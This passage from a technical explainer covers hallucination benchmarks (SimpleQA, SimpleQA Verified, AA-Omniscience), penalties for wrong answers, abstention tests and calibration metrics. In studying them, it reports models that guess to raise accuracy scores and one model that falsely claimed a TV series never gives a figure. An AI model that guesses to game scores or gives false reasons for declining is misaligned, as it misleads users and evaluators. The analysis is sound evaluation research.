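| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 |

The F-score combines the share of all questions that the model got right with the share of its attempts that were right. With $c$ correct, $w$ wrong and $d$ declined responses, it is

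$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2w + d}$$

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have almost the same F-score, although GPT-4o mini gave more than four times as many false answers. Like F1@K, the F-score can reward guessing, because a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For Claude 3 Haiku, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right would have raised the expected score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the problem, prove that a guess with at least an even chance of being right always raises the expected score, and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead.

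Some questions and reference answers are also faulty. When a third trainer answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the judge marked 56 answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and attributed 15 to errors by the judge and 13 to errors by the trainer. The other 28 came from problems in the questions, which puts SimpleQA's error rate at about 3%. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked for the year in which an exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but there were two such years. A model that made no factual errors would therefore score about 97%, and differences between models near that score would mean little.

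### SimpleQA Verified

A year later, Google researchers published a smaller, cleaner version. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that the original was repetitive as well as partly wrong. It contained 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities came into being, and about a third of all its answers were dates. A model with a particular weakness on dates would therefore have looked less knowledgeable than it was. They cut the set down in stages:

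| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Allow each source page to support only one question | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and the kinds of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources, and correct others | 1,073 |
| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 |

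Haas and colleagues removed 145 questions because of conflicting sources, or 12% of those remaining at that stage. That is far more than the 3% error rate in the original estimate. Their test was broader, since they removed any numerical question whose sources differed from the reference answer by more than 5%. Earlier, when choosing between questions, they had also preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. All three models are likely to be marked wrong on a question with a wrong reference answer, so this preference probably raised the share of faulty questions too.

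Haas and colleagues also changed the judge's instructions to include an explicit range for numerical answers. The reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282, for example, and the judge accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts still need an exact match. Adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

Another change affects what counts as a hallucination. Suppose a model replies that Barack Obama's daughters are either Malia and Sasha or Malia and Jackie. This reply is incorrect under SimpleQA's original instructions, but SimpleQA Verified counts it as not attempted because the model never commits to one of the options.

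The launch results show the models of mid-2025. The shares are percentages of all questions:

| Subject model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 24.6 |

On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were each right on about 54% of the questions they attempted. Opus 4 declined more often and gave well under half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, but it ranked seventh of 13 models because the benchmark keeps the F-score, which still favours guessing.

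The selection of hard questions may also have lowered some models' scores more than others'. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower than on the original SimpleQA. The models used to select the hard questions included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is closely related to the two Claude 4 models. But they also included Gemini 2.0 Flash, and no Gemini 2.5 model lost more than 1.4 points, so the selection can't fully explain the differences.

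All these scores come from models without search tools. With search, models score nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so the test measures what a model remembers and does not predict how often a chatbot with web access will get the same facts wrong.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which neither version of SimpleQA does in its main score. Jackson and colleagues built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. At launch in 2025 it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the vague ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It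 dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last edited, because answering it takes knowledge of one web page rather than of the subject. Because GPT-5 chose the wording, the test may slightly favour OpenAI's models.

The subject model has no search tools. The prompt tells it to give only the answer and to make clear if it doesn't know, because admitting this is better than giving a wrong answer. A wrong answer is therefore stronger evidence of hallucination than on a test with no such instruction, where the model might reasonably assume that the user wants its best guess.

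A judge then grades each response as correct, partially correct, wrong or declined, as in the coal coke example. The boundaries between grades can be fine. If a feature first appeared in version 1.5.0 of a software library, "1.5" is wrong. If a model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, it has declined, even if one of them is correct. The judge's original instructions were inconsistent about extra digits. They counted "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer was 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when it was 28 million.

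With $c$, $p$, $w$ and $d$ again as the counts of these four grades, and $N$ as their total, AA-Omniscience reports three figures:

$$A = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad H = \frac{w}{p+w+d}, \qquad S = \frac{c-w}{N}$$

$A$ is accuracy and $H$ is the hallucination rate. $S$ is the *net score* (originally the *Omniscience Index*), which Artificial Analysis multiplies by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. Any two of the figures determine the third. The share of all questions answered wrongly is $A - S$, and therefore

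$$H = \frac{A - S}{1 - A}, \qquad A = \frac{S + H}{1 + H}$$

These identities are useful because announcements often give only one or two of the figures. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' results page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The model therefore answered 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions wrongly. It did not get 32% fully correct, so its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. Rounding in the published figures could move this by about four points either way. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy was (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 59%.

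| | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partially correct or declined | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers plainly right or wrong | 24% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the higher net score because it declines far more often when it lacks the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 came between them with a net score of 48, two points above Fable 5.1. The current version has 3,000 questions, so chance can move a net score like Fable 5.1's by about three points in either direction. The gap between the two Claude models is therefore weak evidence of a difference, while Carbon's lead over Fable 5.1 is harder to attribute to chance.

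By mid-November, newer models had taken the top places for accuracy, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Accuracy alone doesn't show whether either model became more likely to decline.

When a safety filter flags a question put to a Claude Fable model, Anthropic's "fallback" mechanism can pass it to another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened to Claude Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks across its whole set of tests, mostly scientific questions, including some in AA-Omniscience. A small part of the AA-Omniscience score may therefore come from Claude Opus 4.8, which received those questions.

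The best scores were much lower in 2025. At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 matched Grok 4's accuracy of 39%, the highest in the test, but its hallucination rate of 81% implies a net score of about −10, compared with about 0 for Grok 4. Larger open models generally got more questions right but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The ranking also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, while Grok 4 led in health, so the overall table would have misled someone choosing a model for a hospital.

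### What the hallucination rate rewards

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 69% is the share of false answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all its answers. A model can lower this rate by declining, or being vague, on questions it would otherwise get wrong, and the rate gives no direct credit for knowledge.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on 1 November, 4%, but was not among the top three for net score. Its net score was therefore no higher than Fable 5.1's 46, so it got at most about half the questions right. It could still be the best choice for someone who has another way to find the answers it declines to give.

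The rate can also rise sharply when a model's behaviour has changed only a little. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor on the original questions:

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Wrong (calculated from the other figures) | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Net score (calculated) | 43.4 | 43.4 |

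Fable 5.1 answered more questions, and its shares of right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, so the net score didn't change. The hallucination rate rose by nine points because the share of wrong answers, its numerator, grew while the share of questions not fully right, its denominator, shrank from 34.6% to 32.8%. As accuracy rises, the denominator shrinks and each wrong answer raises the rate more. A model that answered 95% of questions correctly and the other 5% wrongly would have a rate of 100%, although only one answer in 20 would be false.

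A model can also lower its hallucination rate by giving partially correct answers, which stay in the denominator but don't count as wrong. For example, a model that is unsure of the last digit of a figure can round it and avoid a hallucination without admitting doubt. The effect was small in these results, where Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and only about 2.4% of its responses were partially correct.

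A model that declines every question gives no right or wrong answers, so its net score is 0 and its hallucination rate is also 0, the best possible. That net score would have earned fourth place at launch, though no model in the launch test came close to declining everything. The lowest share of questions attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. A net score of 0 would now be 54 points behind the leader. It is still higher than the score of a model that gets 45% right and 55% wrong, because a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds.

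The loophole is larger in Artificial Analysis' overall model ranking, the Intelligence Index, which doesn't use the net score. According to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy contributes up to 10 of the index's 100 points, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. A model that declined everything would get 5 of those 15 points, compared with about 8.4 for Fable 5.1 and 10.3 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

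### How version 1.1 changed the questions

By autumn 2026, many of the original questions had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models. Version 1.1, released in October, covers the same number of topics with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models could answer and the 600 it had published, which developers might have used in training. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones.

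Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on v1.1 without having become worse. Removing easy questions lowers accuracy and the net score but not the hallucination rate. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has an accuracy of 60%, a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 50%. If the evaluator removes 30 of the questions it got right, accuracy falls to 43% and the net score to 14, but the hallucination rate stays at 50% because correct answers don't count towards it. The new and corrected questions can change all three figures, and at least one model, Fable 5.1, scored higher on v1.1, with a net score of 46 compared with about 43 on the old questions.

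A model's score can also change even if the questions stay the same. Claude Fable 5 scored 40 in June, but its score works out to about 43 from the September figures. The main reason is probably that Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna between those dates.

The new version also has a public sample, so anyone can run part of the test. At launch, 86 models' scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer may have trained it on them. The sample is less useful for single topics, and Jackson and colleagues warned that even the original 600 public questions were too few for results by subject.

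### Declining for the right reason

Every question in SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience has an answer, so these tests can show how often a model declines but not whether it recognises a question that nobody could answer. Users do ask such questions, for example when they want the date of an event that never happened, or the right dose of a drug without giving the patient's weight. Knowing more facts helps with some of these, but the model must also notice that something in the question is wrong or missing.

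A test of whether a model declines the right questions needs both answerable and unanswerable ones, because a model that declines everything would get full marks on unanswerable questions alone. Suppose two models each see 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and each declines 60 in total. The first declines 50 of the unanswerable questions and 10 of the answerable ones. The second declines 30 of each. They have the same abstention rate, but the second model's decisions to decline are unrelated to whether an answer exists. An evaluator should therefore report the abstention rate separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

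AbstentionBench, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, draws on 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details and answers that nobody knows. The models tested often answered when they should have declined. Larger models did little better, and training in reasoning tended to make the problem worse. These results are too old to show how well today's models do.

A model can give a false reason for declining to answer. One of the SimpleQA Verified questions is how many years the character Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance*, and the reference answer is seven. A model replied that the series never gives an exact number. Haas and colleagues found that the original judge graded such replies inconsistently, and they added examples so that it would reliably mark them as not attempted. That rule suits a test of whether the model produced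 the answer, but the reply is still false, and a user who believed it would stop looking for an answer that exists. To catch such cases, an evaluator has to grade the model's explanation as well as whether it declined.

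## Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each wrong answer, but most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps hallucinations persist, because developers choose between models partly by accuracy, and models that guess score higher on it. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the prompt.

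### Why guessing never loses

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model that declines to answer always scores 0. At least one of the plausible responses must be correct, so their probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1, and at least one of them has a probability above 0. That response's expected score equals this probability, so declining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

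OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model guessing a birthday it has no information about, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Asked about 3,650 such people, a model that always guesses would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and would rank above a model that declined every time. The paper's proof assumes nothing about how the model works, so it also covers models with web search, which still face no penalty for guessing when the search finds nothing.

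Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has an LLM judge rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" may score lower than a partly invented answer. Five of the ten come from the main leaderboard of HELM, a much larger collection that also contains tests where "I don't know" is sometimes the correct answer.

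The proof shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, although accuracy was usually the main result reported throughout that period. They didn't train a model under a different scoring rule to see whether it hallucinated less.

### From penalty to threshold

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, where $L$ is the penalty. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

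$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero, the score for declining, only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

A penalty of 3, for example, gives a threshold $t$ of 0.75. The net score is the case $L = 1$. The idea of penalising errors is decades old.

The proposal first appeared in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. The preprint's formula for the penalty, $t/(1-t)$, gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

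A model that answers a share $c$ of the questions correctly and a share $w$ wrongly scores $c - Lw$. The table shows this score, in points per 100 questions, for GPT-5-mini (16.0% right, 20.8% wrong) and o4-mini (20.6% right, 76.8% wrong) on SimpleQA.

| Penalty | Threshold | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.0 | **20.6** |
| 1 | 0.5 | **−4.8** | −56.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | **−46.4** | −209.8 |
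| 9 | 0.9 | **−171.2** | −670.6 |

The two models swap places at a penalty of about 0.08 points per wrong answer, so a penalty of 0.1 puts GPT-5-mini first. The crossing point can be much higher for other pairs of models. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon overtakes Fable 5.1 only when the penalty reaches about 0.5.

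A model scores below zero when the share of its attempted answers that are right is lower than the threshold. GPT-5-mini got 43% of its attempts right, so it scores below zero at a penalty of 1, where the threshold is 50%.

Published scores may use a different scale. Kalai and colleagues' experiment gives 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for declining and 0 for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives $1-t$, 0 and $-t$, so at a threshold of 0.85 a correct answer scores 0.15 and an error scores −0.85. All three scales rank models identically at a given threshold, but the gaps between models differ in size. At a threshold of 0.9, a gap of 0.10 on the penalty scale is 0.01 on the other two.

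### Stating the rule in the prompt

The scores in the table are somewhat unfair, because neither model was told about the penalty. A model told that it will lose 9 points for an error might abstain more often. Kalai and colleagues call a question an *open rubric* if the prompt makes clear how the grader treats errors and abstentions. In their own prompts, they tell the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below the threshold, and how much credit it gets for abstaining. At a threshold of 0, they tell it never to abstain.

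Some human exams work this way, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Candidates know the penalty for an error before they decide whether to guess. The preprint argues for stating the penalty on leaderboards too, because one model could then adapt to each penalty and score best at all of them. If the penalty is hidden, no model will generally be best at every value, so developers will dispute the choice. Kalai and colleagues also want open rubrics on existing tests such as SWE-bench, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

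Open rubrics can also separate knowledge from willingness to guess. With no rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions and was less accurate than o4-mini. When told never to abstain, it declined only 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more. Only about one in ten of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses was correct, which suggests that it had mostly been declining questions it would have answered wrongly.

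### Four models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In this method, the model answers a question twice and checks whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines to answer.

Each cell below shows a model's average score per question without the method and then with it.

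| Subject model | Accuracy, rule hidden | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule hidden | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

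With the rule hidden, a model's share of wrong answers equals its accuracy minus its score at a penalty of 1. The method cut that share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. It also lowered all four models' accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

With a penalty of 1, the method raised every score whether or not the prompt stated the rule, so the penalty alone is enough for caution to improve scores. Without the method, stating the rule improved the models' scores, most of all Grok 4's, which rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

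Kalai and colleagues report that under open rubrics the method helps at every penalty, including zero. At zero, though, the method is different because the model cannot decline and instead picks the better of its two answers. This gained 1 or 2 points. The comparison does not account for the extra model calls.

The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. When prompted to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, they got fewer than 75% of their answers right.

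Newer models may do better. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 93% of its clear-cut answers on AA-Omniscience, which would keep its score above zero even at a penalty of 9. But that test has different questions, and its prompt doesn't specify the size of the penalty.

### One penalty for many uses

The harm an error does depends on how the user acts on the answer. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. No single penalty suits both cases, and a penalty of 1 still rewards an answer that is only 51% likely to be right.

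Kalai and colleagues respond that the penalty needn't match real-world harm as long as the prompt states it. A test can use several penalties and measure whether the model adjusts. Stating the penalty makes the grading fair, but they concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could follow every stated rule and still guess when a user asks about the lift without giving one. Testing for that requires penalties that fit the context of each question and aren't stated in the prompt.

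The choice is easier for an evaluator with one use in mind. If a wrong answer costs a business three times what a right answer earns it, the penalty is 3. A general leaderboard can publish the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers so that readers can apply their own penalty, although those shares may change if the prompt states a penalty.

### Hedges and grading errors

The three grades (right, wrong and "I don't know") don't clearly cover a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1987", an answer that leaves out a doubtful detail, or a response that asks what the user meant. The preprint calls the grades "a false trichotomy" but defends them as better than two, since they allow for "I don't know". It suggests counting a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, but grants that degrees of error would be more natural. For biographies, FActScore's fact-by-fact approach seems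 more useful.

How researchers treat hedges can change the results considerably. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave Kalai and colleagues' prompts to small open models and counted abstentions in two ways. An LLM judge read the whole reply, while a program looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one reasoning model, the judge counted 20% of the replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%.

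High penalties also magnify mistakes in the test itself. SimpleQA's faulty questions would lower the accuracy of a model that made no factual errors by only about 3 points. At a penalty of 9, the same model would score $0.97 - 9 \times 0.03 = 0.70$. Evaluators who use high penalties therefore need far fewer faulty questions and a more accurate judge than evaluators who report accuracy.

### Do models respond to the penalty or to the wording?

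A model that declines more under an open rubric may be applying the threshold to its own uncertainty, or it may just be reacting to a prompt that mentions abstaining. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 short factual questions. The table shows the average share of questions the models declined at a threshold of 0.75.

| Prompt | Declined |
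|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' rule | 20% |
| The same rule as point penalties | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| The rule, plus a request for a brief reply | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule, plus a line allowing only an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

The threshold itself had almost no effect. A higher threshold should make a model decline more questions, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share declined by 0.8 points with the "I abstain" line and by 5.5 points without it. With that line, the models already declined 93% of the questions at 0.5, which left little room for a rise. But the share rose by at most 3.4 points even for four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of the time.

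Moon also gave the 12 versions the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They still barely responded to the threshold. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose, but they are much larger.

Larger models have shown similar problems, though. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 for models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, yet the models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also put penalties of up to 100 points in the prompts of 11 frontier models, and Moon summarises the effect on abstention as only partial.

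Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that GPT-5 mini responded much more to a reward for declining than to a penalty for errors. Their prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. Whenever the model declined, they made it guess, which showed what it would have answered. With these scores, the model declined 48% of the questions it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 left that share almost unchanged at 47%, while raising the reward for declining to 40 increased it to 78%. At that reward, declining always scored more than answering, but the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

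*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) combined three penalties with three ways of inviting the model to abstain on multiple-choice questions with no correct option. According to Moon, an instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty. This is less surprising given that a correct answer was worth 4 points and the penalties were only 0.5, 1 and 2, so the confidence thresholds for answering ranged only from 11% to 33%.

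There is also good evidence that a model's confidence affects whether it declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and measured four models' confidence before offering them the option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than alternatives such as the topic of the question. One model, Gemma 3 27B, abstained less when the researchers altered its internal activity to raise its confidence, and more when they lowered it.

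The models in that study also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they didn't follow it exactly. Moon notes that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, the most likely one always has at least a 25% chance of being correct, so a model that followed the threshold would have answered every question.

A model's uncertainty therefore seems to affect whether it declines, while the stated number has a weaker and less reliable effect. An evaluator who uses open rubrics should test at least two thresholds with the same wording and check that the model abstains more often at the higher one. Forcing a guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, shows whether the model would have answered wrongly. When their prompt only told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the model withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its correct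 ones. When the prompt included payoffs, asked for the model's confidence and listed principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence", the model withheld 64% of its wrong answers and only 19% of its correct ones.

### Training a model or enforcing the threshold

Developers can also train models to follow a threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its trained models' hallucination rate on a mathematics test fell quickly as the threshold rose.

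Moon had less success with the open model OLMo 3. After training with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold not used in training. Training on four thresholds largely corrected this, so that the model generally answered more questions at lower thresholds. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

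Another option is to have a program decide whether to submit the model's answer. The program asks the model for an answer and a confidence, and withholds the answer if the confidence is below the threshold. Wang and colleagues tried this on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more. It improved the scores of all ten models, but every score stayed below zero because the models were too confident in their wrong answers.

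Moon first corrected the confidence figures using questions with known answers. When those questions came from the same test, the correction gave better scores than the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 0.5. When Moon applied a correction from one set of trivia questions to a set about more obscure subjects, the program answered too often at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than it would have by declining every question.

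## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy with expected calibration error

A program that withholds low-confidence answers can only be as good as the confidence scores it receives. Calibration metrics measure how closely those scores match the accuracy of the answers. They require a confidence score for each answer and a label marking it right or wrong. In the studies below, the labels mostly mark whether an answer is factually correct.

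### Four sources of confidence

A language model writes in *tokens* (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the confidence in option B, with almost no extra computation. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's large models of the time were well calibrated in this format, as long as the prompt showed the lettered options. Open questions are harder because the model divides its probability among phrasings such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one phrasing doesn't show how likely the model is to name Paris.

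Kadavath and colleagues' second method, P(True), avoids this. The evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "True". This probability was better calibrated when the prompt included worked examples. It separated right answers from wrong ones better when the prompt also showed several other answers the model had given to the same question. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before attempting it. These predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of question, where they were poorly calibrated.

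The evaluator can also ask the model for a percentage. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had models choose one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". This works with any model that follows instructions. However, the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt, a limitation *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges in its own test.

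Finally, the evaluator can ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. This method needs only the model's text output, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one.

| Source of confidence | Extra cost | Available for closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Only if the company supplies them |
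| P(True) | One more short query | Only if the company supplies token probabilities |
| Stated percentage | A few more words | Yes |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Several more answers, and a way to compare them | Yes |

Companies often withhold token probabilities for their best models, so most calibration figures for those models come from stated percentages.

### Semantic entropy

Repeated answers seldom match word for word, so the evaluator has to compare their meanings. *Semantic entropy*, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, does this in three steps:

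1. Sample ten answers to the question from the model.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each follows from the other. A language model or an entailment classifier decides this.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is higher the more evenly the answers spread across different meanings.

If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

This version is for closed models. The standard version weights the answers by their token probabilities, and the two perform about equally well. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. If it gave G12C seven times in ten and G12D three times, the entropy would be 0.61, compared with 0 if all ten answers agreed.

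Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five question sets with six open models from around 2023. They used AUROC, explained below, to measure how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, P(True) 0.698, and ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, 0.691. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for current models.

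Semantic entropy detects errors that vary from one attempt to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call *confabulations*. A model that repeats the same popular misconception ten times gets an entropy of 0. The method can also be too strict when it groups answers by meaning. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

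A calibration formula takes probabilities, so it can use the share of answers in the largest group but can't use entropy directly. In the sotorasib example, that share is 0.7.

### Computing expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Naeini and colleagues proposed it in 2015. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it to show that the neural networks of their time, mostly image classifiers, were much worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins, their formula is

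$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
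|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so ECE doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. Subtracting overall accuracy from average confidence does show this. Here the difference is 0.81 − 0.67 = 0.14, so the model is overconfident. This difference equals the ECE only because the model is overconfident in both bins.

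### What a low ECE can hide

Suppose a second model also gets 67 of the 100 answers right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.67. Its ECE is 0, although its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to double-check. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of case to argue that calibration can't be the only criterion.

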